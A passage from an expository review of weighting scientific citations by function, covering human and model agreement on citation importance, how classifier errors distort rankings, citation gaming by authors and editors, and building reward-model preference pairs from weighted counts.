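A larger collection would reduce this problem, but the method still wouldn't measure how good the citing papers are. Every paper starts with one unit of credit, so a poor paper has as much of its own credit to pass on as an excellent one. The share a paper keeps doesn't measure quality either, because a weak paper that cites almost nothing would keep nearly all of its unit.

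### How well people agreed with the tree

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on 50 papers, judged by their authors or by researchers who knew the area. Scoring every paragraph and citation would have taken too long, so each person scored only the main sections and named the four most foundational references.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, ranked sections much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. People who scored the same papers twice agreed with themselves at 0.89. Much of the agreement between Claude and people may come from section length, since a simple rule based on the number of words in each section matched Claude's rankings better than any of the eight small models the team tested.

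Agreement was weaker on references, which matter more for weighting citations. On average, Claude's top four references included 1.72 of the person's four, and those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, included 1.32. Both are well above the 0.4 expected from picking four of 40 references at random. But the team could check the full set of citation scores only against these two language models, not against people.

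People's choices weren't very stable. When the team showed them four references that a model had ranked highly, they said in about 78% of cases that they would add at least one to a revised list, and in about 21% that they had overlooked something important. Some may only have been agreeing with the suggestion, so the team used the original answers for all its tests.

The scores also depend on the team's instructions, which tell the model to give cited work about 80–95% of a paragraph summarising earlier methods and at most 15% of one presenting the paper's new algorithm. This guidance is sensible, but it puts hand-chosen weights back into a method meant to derive them from the text.

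### What classifier errors do to a ranking

Classification errors matter more when influential citations are rare. Suppose 140 of 1,000 citations (14%) are influential, and a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 112 citations correctly and 86 wrongly, so only 57% of the citations it flags are influential.

These error rates are realistic. Valenzuela and colleagues found 90% of the important citations with a precision of about 65%, which implies that they wrongly flagged about 8% of the others as important. Pride and Knoth tried to reproduce the result on nearly the same data but could rebuild only some of the features. At the same recall, their precision was 23%, which implies that they wrongly flagged about half of the others.

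Errors like these can undo the benefit of weighting. Items A and B from the simple model had 1,000 and 120 uses, of which 50 and 60 mattered. The classifier with the 80% and 10% rates gives:

| | Uses | Uses that matter | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Item B | 120 | 60 | 48 | 6 | 54 |

B is worth more, but A has two and a half times as many flagged uses. Most of A's flags are mistakes, and A has more mistaken flags than B because it has more trivial uses that can be misread.

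A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them:

estimated share = (share flagged − 10%) / (80% − 10%)

For A this gives (13.5 − 10) / 70 = 5%, and for B it gives (45 − 10) / 70 = 50%, which are the true shares. But a small change in the error rates can undo the correction. If the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of A's trivial uses instead of 10%, it would flag 154 uses, and the formula would give an estimate of 77 uses that mattered, putting A ahead of B again. The developer therefore needs to measure the error rates separately for each field and kind of paper, using hand-labelled examples.

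### Who sets the weights

The toolkit example shows how much the choice of weights matters. A developer can't avoid that choice, because even a plain count gives every use a weight of 1. The survey of citing authors suggests that equal weights are wrong, since most references had little influence.

A developer could instead fit the weights to data, by asking researchers to rank papers by importance and finding the weights that best reproduce their rankings. The weights would reflect those researchers' tastes, but other people could at least inspect and dispute them.

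Fitting the weights can't make up for an important distinction missing from the list of functions, and as Haan notes, there is no agreed list. A single weight for "use" counts a citation to Lowry's assay the same as a citation to the transformer paper, although the transformer is much harder to replace. Capturing that difference would require a label for how replaceable the cited work was, which none of the schemes has.

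Annotators also disagree about functions, but less when the categories are broad. The two experts in the study by Valenzuela and colleagues agreed on 83.6% of citations when using four grades and 93.9% when using two. Most of the citations were unimportant, so the experts would often agree by chance. If both marked 14.6% as important, 93.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance, of about 0.76, similar to what Teufel's team achieved with 12 functions. Random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of citations, but errors from a shared misunderstanding of what counts as an extension remain.

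### Gaming and fame

Authors control the text that the weights depend on. Under the squared formula, an author can raise the weight of a friend's paper from 1 to 9 by mentioning it two more times. Editors can also influence the text. Zhu and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of authors said an editor had coerced them into adding references, and an editor who can demand a citation can also demand a second mention or more favorable wording.

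Some designs are harder to manipulate than others. In the contribution tree, each paper divides one unit of credit between its authors and its references, so a longer reference list creates no extra credit, and praise for one reference takes credit from the authors or from other references. A developer could also cap what any one citing paper adds and ignore citations between frequent co-authors. Weighting citations by function at least gives very little credit for the easiest trick, a passing mention in an unrelated paper.

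Weighting by influence may also widen the lead of highly cited papers. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, the fitted chance that a citation reflects major influence is about 2.5 times as high for a paper with 1,000 citations as for a paper with one. Counting only the citations that reflect major influence therefore raises the ratio between the two papers from 1,000 to roughly 2,500.

The wider gap is a problem only if the developer wants to measure quality. Authors tended to discover famous papers early, and references they discovered before a project began scored about one point higher for influence, on a five-point scale, than those they found while writing. Exposure therefore affects the function of a paper's citations as well as their number, so weighting by function can build the advantage of exposure into the score.

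Weighting by mentions may have the opposite effect. Thelwall cites a study of millions of papers, which found that works mentioned only once in a text are more likely to be highly cited. That seems to contradict the survey, but a standard method can shape a paper and still need only one mention. If a developer switches from asking authors to counting mentions, famous papers may therefore lose some of their advantage, particularly those cited as tools.

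### Building preference pairs from weighted counts

The citation-trained judges learned from pairs labelled by plain counts. A developer could replace those labels like this:

1. Match papers by field and date, as Tong and colleagues did.
2. Collect the sentences around each citation and have a language model assign a function to each one.
3. Measure the model's error rates on hand-labelled citations from the same field, and correct the totals.
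4. Score each paper with several plausible sets of weights.
5. Keep a pair only if every set picks the same winner by a clear margin, and train the reward model on those labels.

The second step takes the most work because it requires the full text of the citing papers. The developer can skip it for pairs whose counts differ so much that no plausible difference in functions would change the winner.

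The last step would probably exclude the pair of the toolkit and the finding, because the winner depends on the weights. That avoids teaching the model an arbitrary preference, but it also removes the kind of comparison that motivated the weighting. These disputed pairs are the best ones to show researchers, who could say which paper mattered more and why. Their answers could supply the missing labels and help fit the weights.

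The new labels might also be harder for a reward model to learn than plain citation counts, as PageRank was for Li and Jacobson's predictor. A fair test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs of papers, one with plain labels and one with weighted labels, and compare them on pairs that experts had ranked without seeing the counts.

None of the five teams that trained models to predict citation-based measures weighted citations by function. Some related work trains embeddings, which represent papers as lists of numbers so that related papers are close together. *SciRepEval* (2022) includes the task "Highly Influential Citations", with 65,982 query papers and about two million candidates for training and development. *Citation importance-aware document representation learning for large-scale science mapping* (2025) tests embeddings on tasks such as finding the five related papers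 among 30 candidates. These models are trained to identify related papers, but a reward model has to predict which of two papers is better.
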